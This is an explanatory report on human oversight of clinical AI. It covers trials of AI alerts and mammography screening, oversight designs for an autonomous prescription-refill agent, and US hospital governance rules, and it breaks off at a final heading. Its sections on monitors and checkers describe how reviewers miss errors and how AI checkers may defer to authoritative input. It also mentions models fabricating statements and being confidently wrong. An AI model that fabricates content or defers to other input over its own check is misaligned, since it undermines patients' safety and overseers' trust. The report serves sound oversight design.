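The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow the rest. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. If the same clinicians reviewed an AI's finished decisions in the same way, they might well spoil more decisions than they fixed. But the panel judged from records, while the clinicians had met the patients and may have had reasons they didn't write down.

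Clinicians also got better at using the alerts. In the first month of the earlier study, those who could see the red alerts left nearly as many problems unresolved as those who could not. Penda then began coaching them and showing each one how they compared with colleagues, and the unresolved share dropped substantially. So *c* and *o* depend partly on how a clinic manages its staff.

### Swedish mammograms and the second reader

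The MASAI trial tested using AI to reduce human review without eliminating it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The trial randomised nearly 106,000 women to this standard process or to one in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

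Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused trouble. Gommers and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and often mean that screening missed something. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so screening with AI met the trial's criterion for being no worse than standard reading.

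MASAI is some of the best evidence that a health service can safely reduce human review. A second radiologist reading low-risk mammograms has very few cancers to find, but could raise a false alarm for any healthy woman. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial supports dropping the second reader for most women but didn't test dropping the first. The software's marks may account for many of the additional cancers found, but the trial can't separate their effect from that of fewer readings.

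### The argument for dropping routine review

The case for letting an AI act without a clinician approving each action has four premises:

1. On a defined task, the AI causes less harm through its errors than the clinicians who do the task now.
2. A clinician who reviews its output does not prevent more harm than he or she adds.
3. Both of these hold for the patients and data at the clinic that will use it.
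4. The clinic would lose nothing else that matters, or can provide it in another way.

If all four are true, reviewing every case takes time without benefiting patients, even if the AI is imperfect. The clinic could spend that time on people who need a clinician.

For diagnosis from written cases, there is now strong evidence that AI makes fewer errors. Most of these trials used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the gap has probably grown. There is much less evidence about what a reviewer adds. Everett's trial found no measurable benefit, but it used six cases and 30 AI answers, too few to detect a small benefit. A trial could settle the question for refills by randomly sending some of the AI's prescriptions to a clinician, releasing the others directly, and comparing the harm in each group. None of the studies here did this.

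Simulated cases are a weak test because someone has already written them up, and the AI gets a clear answer even when it has to ask for each finding. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, said of older tests, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Real patients forget which tablets they take, or describe chest pain as indigestion. M3 Global Research describes a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in which language models settled on a diagnosis too early when the evidence was uncertain. The researchers concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions autonomously. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently, which should be a much better test.

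Case summaries written for a study can also favour the AI in a less obvious way. The clinicians who write them have already decided what is relevant, which is a large part of diagnosis. Goh and colleagues raised this about their own trial. The objection is weaker for a refill agent, which works from the same chart and questions every time, as long as its developer tested it on real charts, including messy ones.

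Rare catastrophic errors are harder to deal with. If an agent handles a million renewals and gets 99.9% of them right, it makes 1,000 errors. If 10 of those would put a patient in hospital, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors would prevent four hospital stays. If that reviewer also holds up 0.5% of the correct renewals, about 5,000 patients would wait unnecessarily. At 30 seconds each, the reviews would take more than 8,000 hours, or roughly a year of one nurse's work for each hospital stay prevented, and many clinics could put that time to better use.

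That calculation assumes that errors occur one at a time. Software can also repeat an error, for instance if an update makes it ignore a dangerous interaction between lisinopril and another drug. A reviewer then needs to catch only one case to stop the agent. With a 40% chance of catching each error, the chance of missing ten in a row is 0.6%, provided the misses are independent. They may not be, since reviewers can all overlook the same thing. This is the best argument I know of for keeping people involved, but it supports reviewing a sample as much as reviewing every case. If the fault affected 200 patients, a 5% sample would contain about ten of them.

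Some decisions depend on a physical examination. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the prompt, but the software couldn't have listened to his heart itself. The case supports keeping a clinician wherever an examination might change the decision, but not having one approve refills from a desk, since that clinician doesn't examine the patient.

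Consent is a separate matter from accuracy. A patient might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate process in which a person considers her case, but she can't choose it if nobody tells her the process has changed. A clinic could address this by telling patients and letting them ask for a clinician, as Doctronic does, though a patient who would have to wait two months to see one has little choice.

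The last objection is that somebody has to answer to the patient. That requires a responsible person, but not necessarily one who approves each case. Hospital laboratories already release many routine blood results automatically, under a director who answers for the methods but has not seen the individual results. The director can explain to an injured patient how the laboratory checks its machines, but not why anyone thought this result was right for her, because nobody considered it. Few patients would mind this for a potassium measurement, but most probably would for a decision to stop cancer treatment.

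## How can oversight be designed so that it works?

A hospital laboratory can release blood results without someone signing off on each one because it has other ways to detect a faulty machine. An AI agent that renews prescriptions needs similar checks, but clinics have little guidance on which to choose. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should scale with autonomy, or what level of review remains meaningful. Every available method misses some errors, so a workable design must combine several.

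### Approval before each action

Only prior approval (A2) gives a person the chance to catch every error before it reaches the patient. A clinician who must check 400 drafts a day at 30 seconds each would spend 3 hours 20 minutes a day on review. At Penn Medicine, about 120,000 refill requests a week pass a protocol, and checking each one for 30 seconds would take 1,000 hours a week, the work of 25 full-time staff.

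A reviewer probably can't open the chart and check the date of the last potassium test in thirty seconds. At two minutes per draft, reviewing 400 drafts takes 13 hours 20 minutes, more than one person can do in a day. A clinic that assigns only one nurse to the queue therefore limits how thorough the review can be.

Because reviewers tend to become less careful as the software improves, *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* advises hospitals to display the agent's reasoning as well as the proposed action, allow enough time for a real review, and track how often reviewers override the agent. A near-zero override rate may mean that reviewers are approving requests without checking them, or that the agent is nearly always right. Hospitals can distinguish the two only by using test requests with known errors.

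Pan and colleagues propose adjusting the reviewer's effort to how badly a wrong output could hurt the patient, how urgent or irreversible the action is, how uncertain or disputed the output is, and how likely bias is to distort this kind of decision. A low-risk case would get a brief look, while a high-risk one would require the clinician to reason independently and record a specific rationale. They would reserve mandatory pauses for high-risk decisions, because clinicians learn to click through interruptions that appear all day.

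### Google's test of physician approval

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested physician approval with g-AMIE, a restricted version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. g-AMIE interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or advice about their own care. Afterwards, it writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads the note and message alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

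Actors played 60 scripted patients, each interviewed once by g-AMIE, once by an early-career primary care physician, and once by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the 20 physicians, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants were not allowed to give advice. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, acted as overseers without knowing who had conducted each interview. Independent physicians then rated the results, including each note before and after editing.

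| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

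The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits tended to help the human groups, whose diagnoses left more to correct. This pattern would be expected because a good first answer has fewer errors to fix and more correct content that an edit can spoil, though Vedadi and colleagues point out that regression towards the mean could also produce it.

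The edits generally improved the advice on follow-up but generally worsened the choice of tests. Overseers consistently corrected fabricated statements in g-AMIE's output. But the independent physicians judged that the overseers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. This comparison is indirect because the times come from different studies. Overseers still found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

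The comparison between g-AMIE and the clinicians deserves little weight, because physicians rarely interview patients by text while withholding their opinion, and those in the study had no training in it. The scenarios also had known answers, the patients were actors, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. The finding about edits is more informative, because the study compared the same notes before and after review. But the overseers had no training in the task and could not ask the patient a quick question, so their edits might have been better if they'd had both.

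### Review while the action can still be stopped

A clinician can have a period in which to stop each action instead of approving it beforehand. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan. The general practitioner assigned to each conversation must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. This requires a doctor on duty whenever patients are writing, and a patient may act on a bad reply before the doctor reviews it.

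Delaying an AI system's actions so that the clinic can cancel them works better for refills than for messages. A patient with a week of tablets left loses nothing if her renewal waits until the afternoon, and until then the clinic can stop it without contacting the pharmacy.

The clinic still has to decide what happens when nobody reviews the renewal in time. If it goes out anyway, renewals will go out unreviewed when reviewers are busy. If it stays in the queue, someone has to review every renewal, as with prior approval. Delay therefore works best when something else, such as a sample or an alarm, directs the reviewer to a small part of the queue.

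### What a random sample can show

Reviewing a random sample costs far less than reviewing everything, and it measures the error rate instead of trying to catch each error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen renewals contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a simple approximation for the highest rate still compatible with a clean sample:

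highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Utah uses batches of 250 reviewed actions to decide when a group of drugs may advance. If a batch shows no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one in 83, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews with no serious errors.

Both figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. The physicians in the inbox simulation caught only about a third of the flawed drafts. With reviewers like them, 250 clean reviews could still mean an error rate as high as 3.6%, and it would take about 9,000 clean reviews to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

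The strength of the evidence depends on how many cases reviewers check, and hardly at all on what share of all cases they check. Utah's agreement sets that share at 5–10% of monthly renewals in the last phase, and Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic's co-founder put it at 10%. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes Doctronic's own data, in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. That averages at most 67 a month, so a 10% sample would contain about seven cases. At that rate, 3,000 reviews would take about 36 years.

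The same data include 13 reviewed renewals with safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. These are at least 0.56% of the renewals reviewed, because physicians reviewed at most 2,317 requests. This suggests that a target of 0.1% would be demanding, although a safety concern is not an injury and Doctronic reports no adverse events.

Sampling is also slow to catch individual errors. With a 5% sample, reviewers see an average of one in every 20 errors, and the review does not protect the other 19 patients.

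### Escalation by risk or uncertainty

With escalation, doubtful cases go to a clinician and the software finishes the rest. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes thresholds for each task that determine whether an agent may act alone, needs confirmation, or must refer the action to a clinician. In kidney care, for example, an agent might monitor laboratory values and identify missing tests automatically.

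Handling the escalated cases can take longer than checking all the drafts. Doctronic's software escalated 28% of cases in its early results. At that rate, 112 of 400 requests would go to a clinician, taking 5 hours 36 minutes at three minutes each. Most of them would have needed a clinician's attention anyway, but the agent would not empty the inbox.

Fixed rules are easier to check than a model's own estimate of its uncertainty, because a language model can be confidently wrong. But researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, note that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They observe that public materials do not show that Doctronic's system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes.

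A clinic can partly fix this by treating missing information as a reason to escalate. An agent that finds no recent potassium result would then pass the request to a nurse. The rule doesn't help if another hospital measured a high potassium last week and the clinic's chart still shows a normal result from the spring.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI can read every case at little cost. In Google's study, a guardrail agent screened each of g-AMIE's replies for individual medical advice before the patient saw it, and could revise a reply up to three times. The standard it had to apply was uncertain, because three people who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AI conversations agreed on 80% of them. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also provides for a language model to review every patient interaction.

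Suppose the refill agent is wrong in 1% of cases and the checker catches 80% of its errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, the error rate falls to 0.2%. But if the errors all come from an outdated medication list that both systems read, the checker may catch none. A checker that also flags 5% of correct renewals would add about 20 needless reviews on a day with 400 requests.

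*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that models tend to agree with the most recent authoritative input. A model that checks an agent should therefore reach its own decision before it sees the agent's. Where possible, it should also do a different job from the agent. Ordinary code can compare a potassium result with a limit more reliably than a language model can, so the checking model is more useful for reading what the patient typed. A patient who writes that she has "gone funny on the stairs" may be describing a drop in blood pressure that a yes-or-no question about fainting missed.

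### Permissions, identities and logs

Limited permissions make some wrong actions impossible, whereas the methods described so far try to detect wrong actions. SMART on FHIR, a technical standard for connecting software to health records, lets a hospital specify which kinds of data an agent may read or change. The refill agent could be permitted to read blood pressures, laboratory results and the medication list, but to write only renewals of listed drugs at their existing doses. It then could not double a dose, even if its instructions or a confused patient led it to try.

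Vendors often ask for broad access because it simplifies installation, and *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* advises hospitals to negotiate it down. But tight limits deprive the agent of clinically useful information. For example, an agent that cannot read visit notes will not learn that the patient told her physician about two falls. Permissions also do not prevent mistakes when the agent does something it is allowed to do, such as renewing the right drug for the wrong patient.

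The agent also needs its own account. If it works through a nurse's login, it inherits all her permissions, and nobody can tell afterwards which renewals she approved and which the software sent. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* argues that a system must evaluate authority at the moment of action, since the conditions that justified it may have changed. For example, if an agent assesses a renewal request at nine in the morning and a nurse records a pregnancy at noon, only a fresh check will stop the agent from sending the prescription at three.

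A complete log records which agent acted, when, for which patient, using what data, and with what result. For a refill, the clinic should also keep the potassium value the agent received and the protocol and model versions. The agent's own written explanation is a less reliable record.

Logs become useful once someone finds an error. If one patient received lisinopril because the agent had misread a unit of measurement, staff can search the log and find any other affected patients the same day. Logs don't prevent errors by themselves, and a hospital can store millions of entries that nobody reads.

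### Automatic suspension

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that clinical agents disengage when they leave the range of conditions they can handle, as an aircraft's autopilot does. A hospital has to decide in advance what makes the agent pause, who may stop or restart it, how staff will do its work while it is paused, and how often to test these arrangements. A test may reveal, for example, that the fallback depends on someone who does not work weekends.

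Suspending the agent when an alarm goes off suits faults that change its overall pattern of decisions. If the share of requests it approves jumps from 60% to 85% overnight, something has probably broken. A single mistaken renewal for a patient with kidney failure barely changes that share, so an alarm based on totals will not catch it. Sensitive alarms can also disrupt staff, because every false alarm sends them the whole queue without warning. Dinc and Ardic would also monitor differences between groups of patients, which an overall rate can hide.

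### Recording authority and the evidence for it

Someone has to decide which of these methods applies to which action. Liu and Liu propose two documents for this: an automation scope of practice, which records what the system may do and when, and an autonomy safety case, which links that authority to evidence.

The term "scope of practice" comes from the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. An entry for software has to be more specific because software, unlike a nurse, may not recognise an unusual case within its scope and ask for help. An entry such as "Renews lisinopril at the existing dose for 90 days, if the chart contains a normal potassium result from the past year" is specific enough for a programmer to enforce and an auditor to check.

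In June, Pan and colleagues had described how to write such a document. A hospital assigns each task one of four tiers and then names who may act on the output. Refills are not among their examples. Renewing a drug under a protocol resembles the follow-up scheduling they would leave to software. But they also hold that AI output cannot by itself commit a patient to action, which would rule out an A3 refill agent. The November paper, which shares two authors with the June paper, allows for delegated action.

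The safety case should show a sceptic why this permission is reasonable here. For the refill agent, the claim might be that serious errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 renewals. The evidence would be that reviewers checked enough renewals at this clinic and found no serious errors, together with proof that they could spot such errors. The remaining risks would include results from other hospitals never reaching the chart. The safety case should also list what would invalidate the claim, such as a new model version, so that the permission ends if the claim is no longer justified.

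Both documents can become a formality, especially if the people who want to deploy the agent also write the case for it. Liu and Liu say their examples show how to classify systems and do not establish that delegated action is safe.

### A design for the refill agent

Suppose a large clinic receives 400 refill requests a day. About 100 are for four common drugs, and 60 of those pass the protocol. The clinical limits below are examples, and the clinic's physicians and pharmacists would need to set their own.

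| Part of the design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted drugs | Lisinopril, losartan and amlodipine for blood pressure; atorvastatin for cholesterol |
| Permitted action | Renew at the existing dose for up to 90 days, no more than three times between visits |
| Excluded patients | Under 18; pregnant or able to become pregnant; kidney disease or heart failure; hospital stay or dose change in the past three months; taking spironolactone or potassium supplements |
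| Required data | Visit and blood pressure from the past 12 months; for lisinopril and losartan, also normal kidney function and a potassium no higher than 5.0 mmol/L in that time |
| Escalation to a nurse or pharmacist | Any missing, old or conflicting data; any new symptom; fewer than three days of tablets left; any request for a person |
| Urgent escalation | Swelling of the face or tongue, fainting or chest pain |

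The short drug list leaves out much of what Utah permits, including blood thinners, where a mistake can cause a stroke or a serious bleed. The exclusions will also inconvenience many healthy women under 50 by sending them to a nurse. The clinic could relax that rule once it had a dependable way to ask about pregnancy.

The agent may approve a request or escalate it, but may not refuse it. The agent has its own account. Ordinary code repeats the checks on data and exclusions just before each prescription is sent, and a second model checks the patient's messages for symptoms.

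The agent starts at A2. A nurse or pharmacist opens the chart and spends two minutes on each of the day's 60 renewals, or two hours in total. The clinic mixes in test requests with planted errors, such as an outdated potassium result. A serious error is a renewal that should not have gone out and could plausibly have put the patient in hospital. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors, the clinic needs about 3,300 renewals with no serious error found, or 55 working days, to show that the serious error rate is below 0.1%. If reviewers find a serious error, the clinic fixes the cause and starts counting again.

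This standard is strict enough that an agent that makes a serious error only once in 5,000 renewals would fail the first attempt about 45% of the time. It is weaker for each individual drug, because the evidence covers the four drugs together. If each accounts for a quarter of the renewals, the clinic can rule out only error rates above about 0.4% for lisinopril alone.

At A3, the day's 60 approved renewals wait until three in the afternoon. A reviewer spends 26 minutes checking 12 of them, chosen at random, and one test request. If the 12 contain no serious error, all 60 go out. If the reviewer is absent, none go out and staff take over the queue. The reviews cover about 3,000 renewals a year, enough to renew the evidence annually. If a software fault made 5% of renewals wrong, a week's sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong renewal. A fault affecting one renewal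 in 1,000 would take about four months on average to appear in the sample.

The stopping rule returns the agent to A2 in any of these cases:

- A reviewer, pharmacist or patient reports one confirmed serious error.
- No new laboratory results have reached the chart for four hours during a working day.
- The share of requests that pass moves outside 45–75% in a day.
- Reviewers catch fewer than 90% of the test requests over three months.
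- The developer changes the model, or the clinic changes the protocol.

With 100 requests a day and a usual pass rate of 60%, the daily rate would fall outside that range by chance only about once in 700 working days. False alarms would be more frequent in real clinics, which have busy Mondays and holiday weeks. Any nurse or pharmacist may stop the agent, but only a named physician and a named pharmacist together may restart it. Once a quarter, the clinic switches the agent off for a day so that staff can practise handling all 100 requests themselves.

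If the developer updates the model every three months and each update requires another 55 working days of full review, the last stopping condition will keep the agent at A2 nearly all the time. The clinic could instead run the new version on the requests in its log and have staff examine only the decisions that changed. This is much faster, but it can't show whether the new version asks patients the right questions, so a shorter period of full review would still be sensible.

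When everything works, the design saves about an hour and a half of staff time a day compared with a two-minute check of every renewal. It saves nothing for a clinic that now spends 20 seconds on each, because those checks take 20 minutes a day and the design's daily sample takes 26. A clinic with a tenth of the volume would need more than two years to collect the 3,300 renewals, so it would have to rely partly on evidence from larger clinics. That evidence can't show whether the smaller clinic's own laboratory results reach the chart.

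## What must a hospital or clinic do before and after deployment?

No federal law in the United States specifically requires a hospital to set up an AI committee, test a clinical AI system on its own patients or keep measuring the system's performance after deployment. Federal law requires hospitals to protect patient data and to look for discrimination in the tools they use. Some states also require hospitals to tell patients about AI, but most other oversight measures are voluntary.

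The main voluntary guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The AMA's eight-step toolkit covers similar topics. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) lists the toolkit's steps, which begin with choosing accountable executives and go on to writing policies, vetting vendors, monitoring the tools and preparing staff.

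The table follows the lisinopril refill agent from the first request to its retirement.

| Step | Binding US law | Voluntary guidance or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Name an owner and a committee | None specific to AI | Joint Commission and CHAI; AMA toolkit |
| Classify the risk | None specific to AI | Joint Commission and CHAI |
| Get evidence from the vendor | A duty on health record developers, ending December 28, 2026 | Joint Commission and CHAI; AMA toolkit |
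| Look for discrimination | Yes, for recipients of federal money | Joint Commission and CHAI go further |
| Test on local patients | None specific to AI | Joint Commission and CHAI |
| Run silently, then release in stages | None specific to AI | Advice only |
| Train staff | None specific to AI | Joint Commission and CHAI; AMA toolkit |
| Monitor | A general duty on hospitals to track harm to patients | Joint Commission and CHAI; AMA toolkit |
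| Report incidents | Yes, for hospitals, if the system is a medical device | Joint Commission and CHAI |
| Tell patients | In some states | Joint Commission and CHAI |
| Withdraw the system | General rules on patient data and records | Advice only |

### An owner, a committee and a policy

Justice lists eight executives, from the chief medical officer to the general counsel, who might share accountability for a tool such as the refill agent. The AMA recommends that, below these executives, advisory councils review technologies and front-line staff in each specialty help adapt them. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a similar structure that includes someone with technical expertise. They also recommend regular reports to the hospital's board on how staff use AI and what has gone wrong. An existing committee can take on the work.

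A hospital should make one named executive accountable for the agent, because eight executives can share accountability without any of them acting. If a nurse has to stop the agent on a Friday night, that executive should find the staff to clear the queue and later decide whether the hospital keeps the agent.

The committee also needs a written policy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*, the AMA wants every policy to cover at least permitted and prohibited uses, transparency, how long to keep certain information, and training. The article's examples are about staff using chatbots, such as drafting patient letters (permitted) or entering patients' details into a public tool (prohibited). A hospital that copied only these examples would have no rule on whether software may send a prescription.

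Since June 2026, the Joint Commission has offered hospitals voluntary certification of their AI programmes. It covers five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. According to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026), the certification does not validate individual products, and applicants need not be accredited. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a network in New Jersey, announced that it was the first to earn the certification.

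A certificate shows that a hospital has a process for finding bad products, whether or not it has found any. The programme is too new for anyone to know whether certified hospitals harm fewer patients.

### Sorting requests by risk

The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest sorting tools by how directly they affect a patient's care and how much harm a failure could do. Tools that affect treatment need more frequent checks than those that help with paperwork. The committee should put the refill agent in the first group, even if its vendor calls it administrative, because the patient receives any medication it renews in error.

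A hospital can receive an AI model without requesting it, because its health record vendor may add one in a routine software update. No committee will review such a model unless someone reads the release notes. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, and that 79% of those hospitals used models from their health record vendor.

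### Evidence from the vendor

Federal rules have required developers to supply some of this evidence, but only for some tools. Since January 2025, developers of certified health records have had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card, for each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what the cards contain, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. Developers have also had to manage the tools' risks.

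Both duties end on December 28, 2026, under *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5 from ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software. ONC first proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). The final rule drops 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC therefore dropped 20 fewer criteria than it had proposed, but it still ended the model cards, although most public comments on them opposed doing so.

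According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the non-discrimination rule. The first argument is probably true, but it only supports taking the cards off the clinician's screen, because a committee deciding whether to buy a tool has more use for them. The third is weaker, because much decision support is exempt from FDA review.

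The cards were never a strong safeguard, though, because developers wrote them and even an accurate card could describe a poor model. They also covered only tools that came with the certified record, so a refill agent from another company had no card unless the record's developer supplied the agent.

The hospital now has to ask for the same information in its contract. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend asking how the vendor tested the tool for its intended use and checked it for bias, and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. Nonalgorithmic suggests requiring all 31 attributes, both in the contract and with every model update. A hospital with existing tools could also save the current cards before December 28.

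The contract should require the vendor to give notice before any model change and should state who monitors performance. It will probably also specify who pays if a patient is harmed. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires a vendor that handles identifiable patient data for the hospital to sign an agreement to protect that data.

### The duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every hospital and most clinics. A 2024 regulation applies this ban to the use of "patient care decision support tools", a term that also covers paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

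The refill agent is almost certainly such a tool. It excludes patients under 18 and anyone who could become pregnant, and the usual formula for kidney function uses age and sex. The regulation doesn't forbid these inputs, and here they protect patients. But if women under 50 wait three days for a nurse while men get the same drug that afternoon, the hospital has a problem it could reasonably fix, for instance by having a nurse clear the women's requests first.

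The duty to identify tools covers only those that use traits such as race as inputs, which leaves a large gap. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used program that chose patients for extra help with complex illness. It did not use race, but it used predicted health costs as a measure of need, and less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital that searched only for tools with race as an input would have missed this one, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

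The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals check an AI system's results in the populations they serve, whatever inputs the system uses. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarises this as testing on local data and auditing regularly for bias. These checks would be more likely to detect the bias in a program like the one Obermeyer studied, provided the hospital measured illness and not just cost.

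### Testing on local patients

A sepsis alert from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, shows why a hospital should test a product even if hundreds of others already use it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model behind the alert. AUC is the chance that a model scores a patient with the disease higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and flagged 18% of all stays.

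Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, which it said hospitals need to do before using it. If hospitals do need to tune the model, that is a reason to test it locally.

The usefulness of an alert also depends on how common the disease is. At Michigan, about 7% of stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 33% of them and gave no alert in 83% of the others. In 1,000 stays, that is about 23 correct alerts and 158 false ones, or roughly one correct alert in eight. If the same model performed equally well in a hospital where only 3% of stays involve sepsis, it would give about 10 correct alerts and 165 false ones, or one correct alert in 18. Nurses there would have much more reason to ignore the alerts.

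*Clinical Domain*, a guide for academic medical centres, recommends recalibration, which means adjusting a model or its thresholds to fit local patients. It also advises caution with tools that vendors have validated only in academic centres.

Many hospitals skip local tests of their predictive models. In Nong's analysis, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. A federal analysis of the following year's survey found higher shares, about 80% for accuracy and 75% for bias. Both analyses rely on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital that tested some models may not have tested all of them. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to test.

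The hospital can run the refill agent on last year's requests and have staff examine the cases where its decision differs from the original one. The most likely local faults are routine data problems, such as a laboratory filing potassium under two names or another clinic's results arriving as scanned pages that the agent can't read.

### Silent running and staged release

A replay of past requests uses charts that are now complete, so the agent may see a potassium result that arrived two days after the original decision. Silent running, which the FDA's discussion paper calls shadow deployment, avoids this because the agent decides on live requests without sending anything.

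If 60 requests pass the agent's checks each working day, the agent will decide to approve about 1,200 during a month of silent running. If staff disagreed with 5% of those decisions, reviewers would have 60 cases to study. Reviewers should also read some cases where the agent and staff agreed, because both may have missed the same thing. Silent running can't show how people will behave once the agent is live. Nurses may stop looking at the chart, and patients may learn which answers get a quick renewal.

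The hospital would then release the agent at one clinic, with a person approving each renewal, before expanding the agent to other sites or letting it act alone.

A hospital or clinic must train staff before the first live case. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend role-specific training as well as general education about AI. For example, a nurse who works with the refill agent needs to know which patients it excludes and how to stop it. Training has limits, though, since physicians in the trial from Pakistan still followed wrong advice after a 20-hour course.

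### When performance drifts

A system that passed every test can get worse without anyone changing it, which is usually called drift. This can happen because of changes in the patients, in how staff record information, or in the treatments physicians prefer. The developer may also replace the model.

Michigan turned off the Epic sepsis alert in April 2020 because the pandemic had produced so many spurious alerts. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients triggering an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% across 24 US hospitals as COVID-19 arrived. The model was the same, but the wards were full of patients with fever and respiratory failure.

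That change was sudden enough for nurses to notice. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* warns that performance can also decline gradually, and that systems for reporting individual incidents are bad at detecting this. One missed case of sepsis would not suggest a decline, because clinicians also missed some cases before the alert existed.

Joint Commission and CHAI therefore recommend testing the AI regularly, comparing its outputs with known answers, checking that the data are current, and using a dashboard. For the refill agent, the hospital could track how many renewed patients later have high potassium or go to the emergency department. It should also record how often reviewers reverse the agent and why. Such records can reveal frequent reversals, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which companies use AI to review requests for coverage. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas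 the AI approved 62% of requests and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the reviewers reversed more than half of the cases that the AI didn't approve.

Sepsis software has improved since 2021. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. *Clinical Domain* describes a newer tool from the company Bayesian Health, which Cleveland Clinic tested locally before rolling it out. By the clinic's own figures, across more than 760,000 patient encounters, the tool found 46% more sepsis cases than older tools and cut false alerts tenfold. These figures measure detection and don't show whether more patients survived.

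Federal transparency rules introduced after 2021 are about to end, so a hospital that buys a predictive tool in 2027 will have about as much right to see the tool's performance data as Michigan had in 2021.

### Incidents and withdrawal

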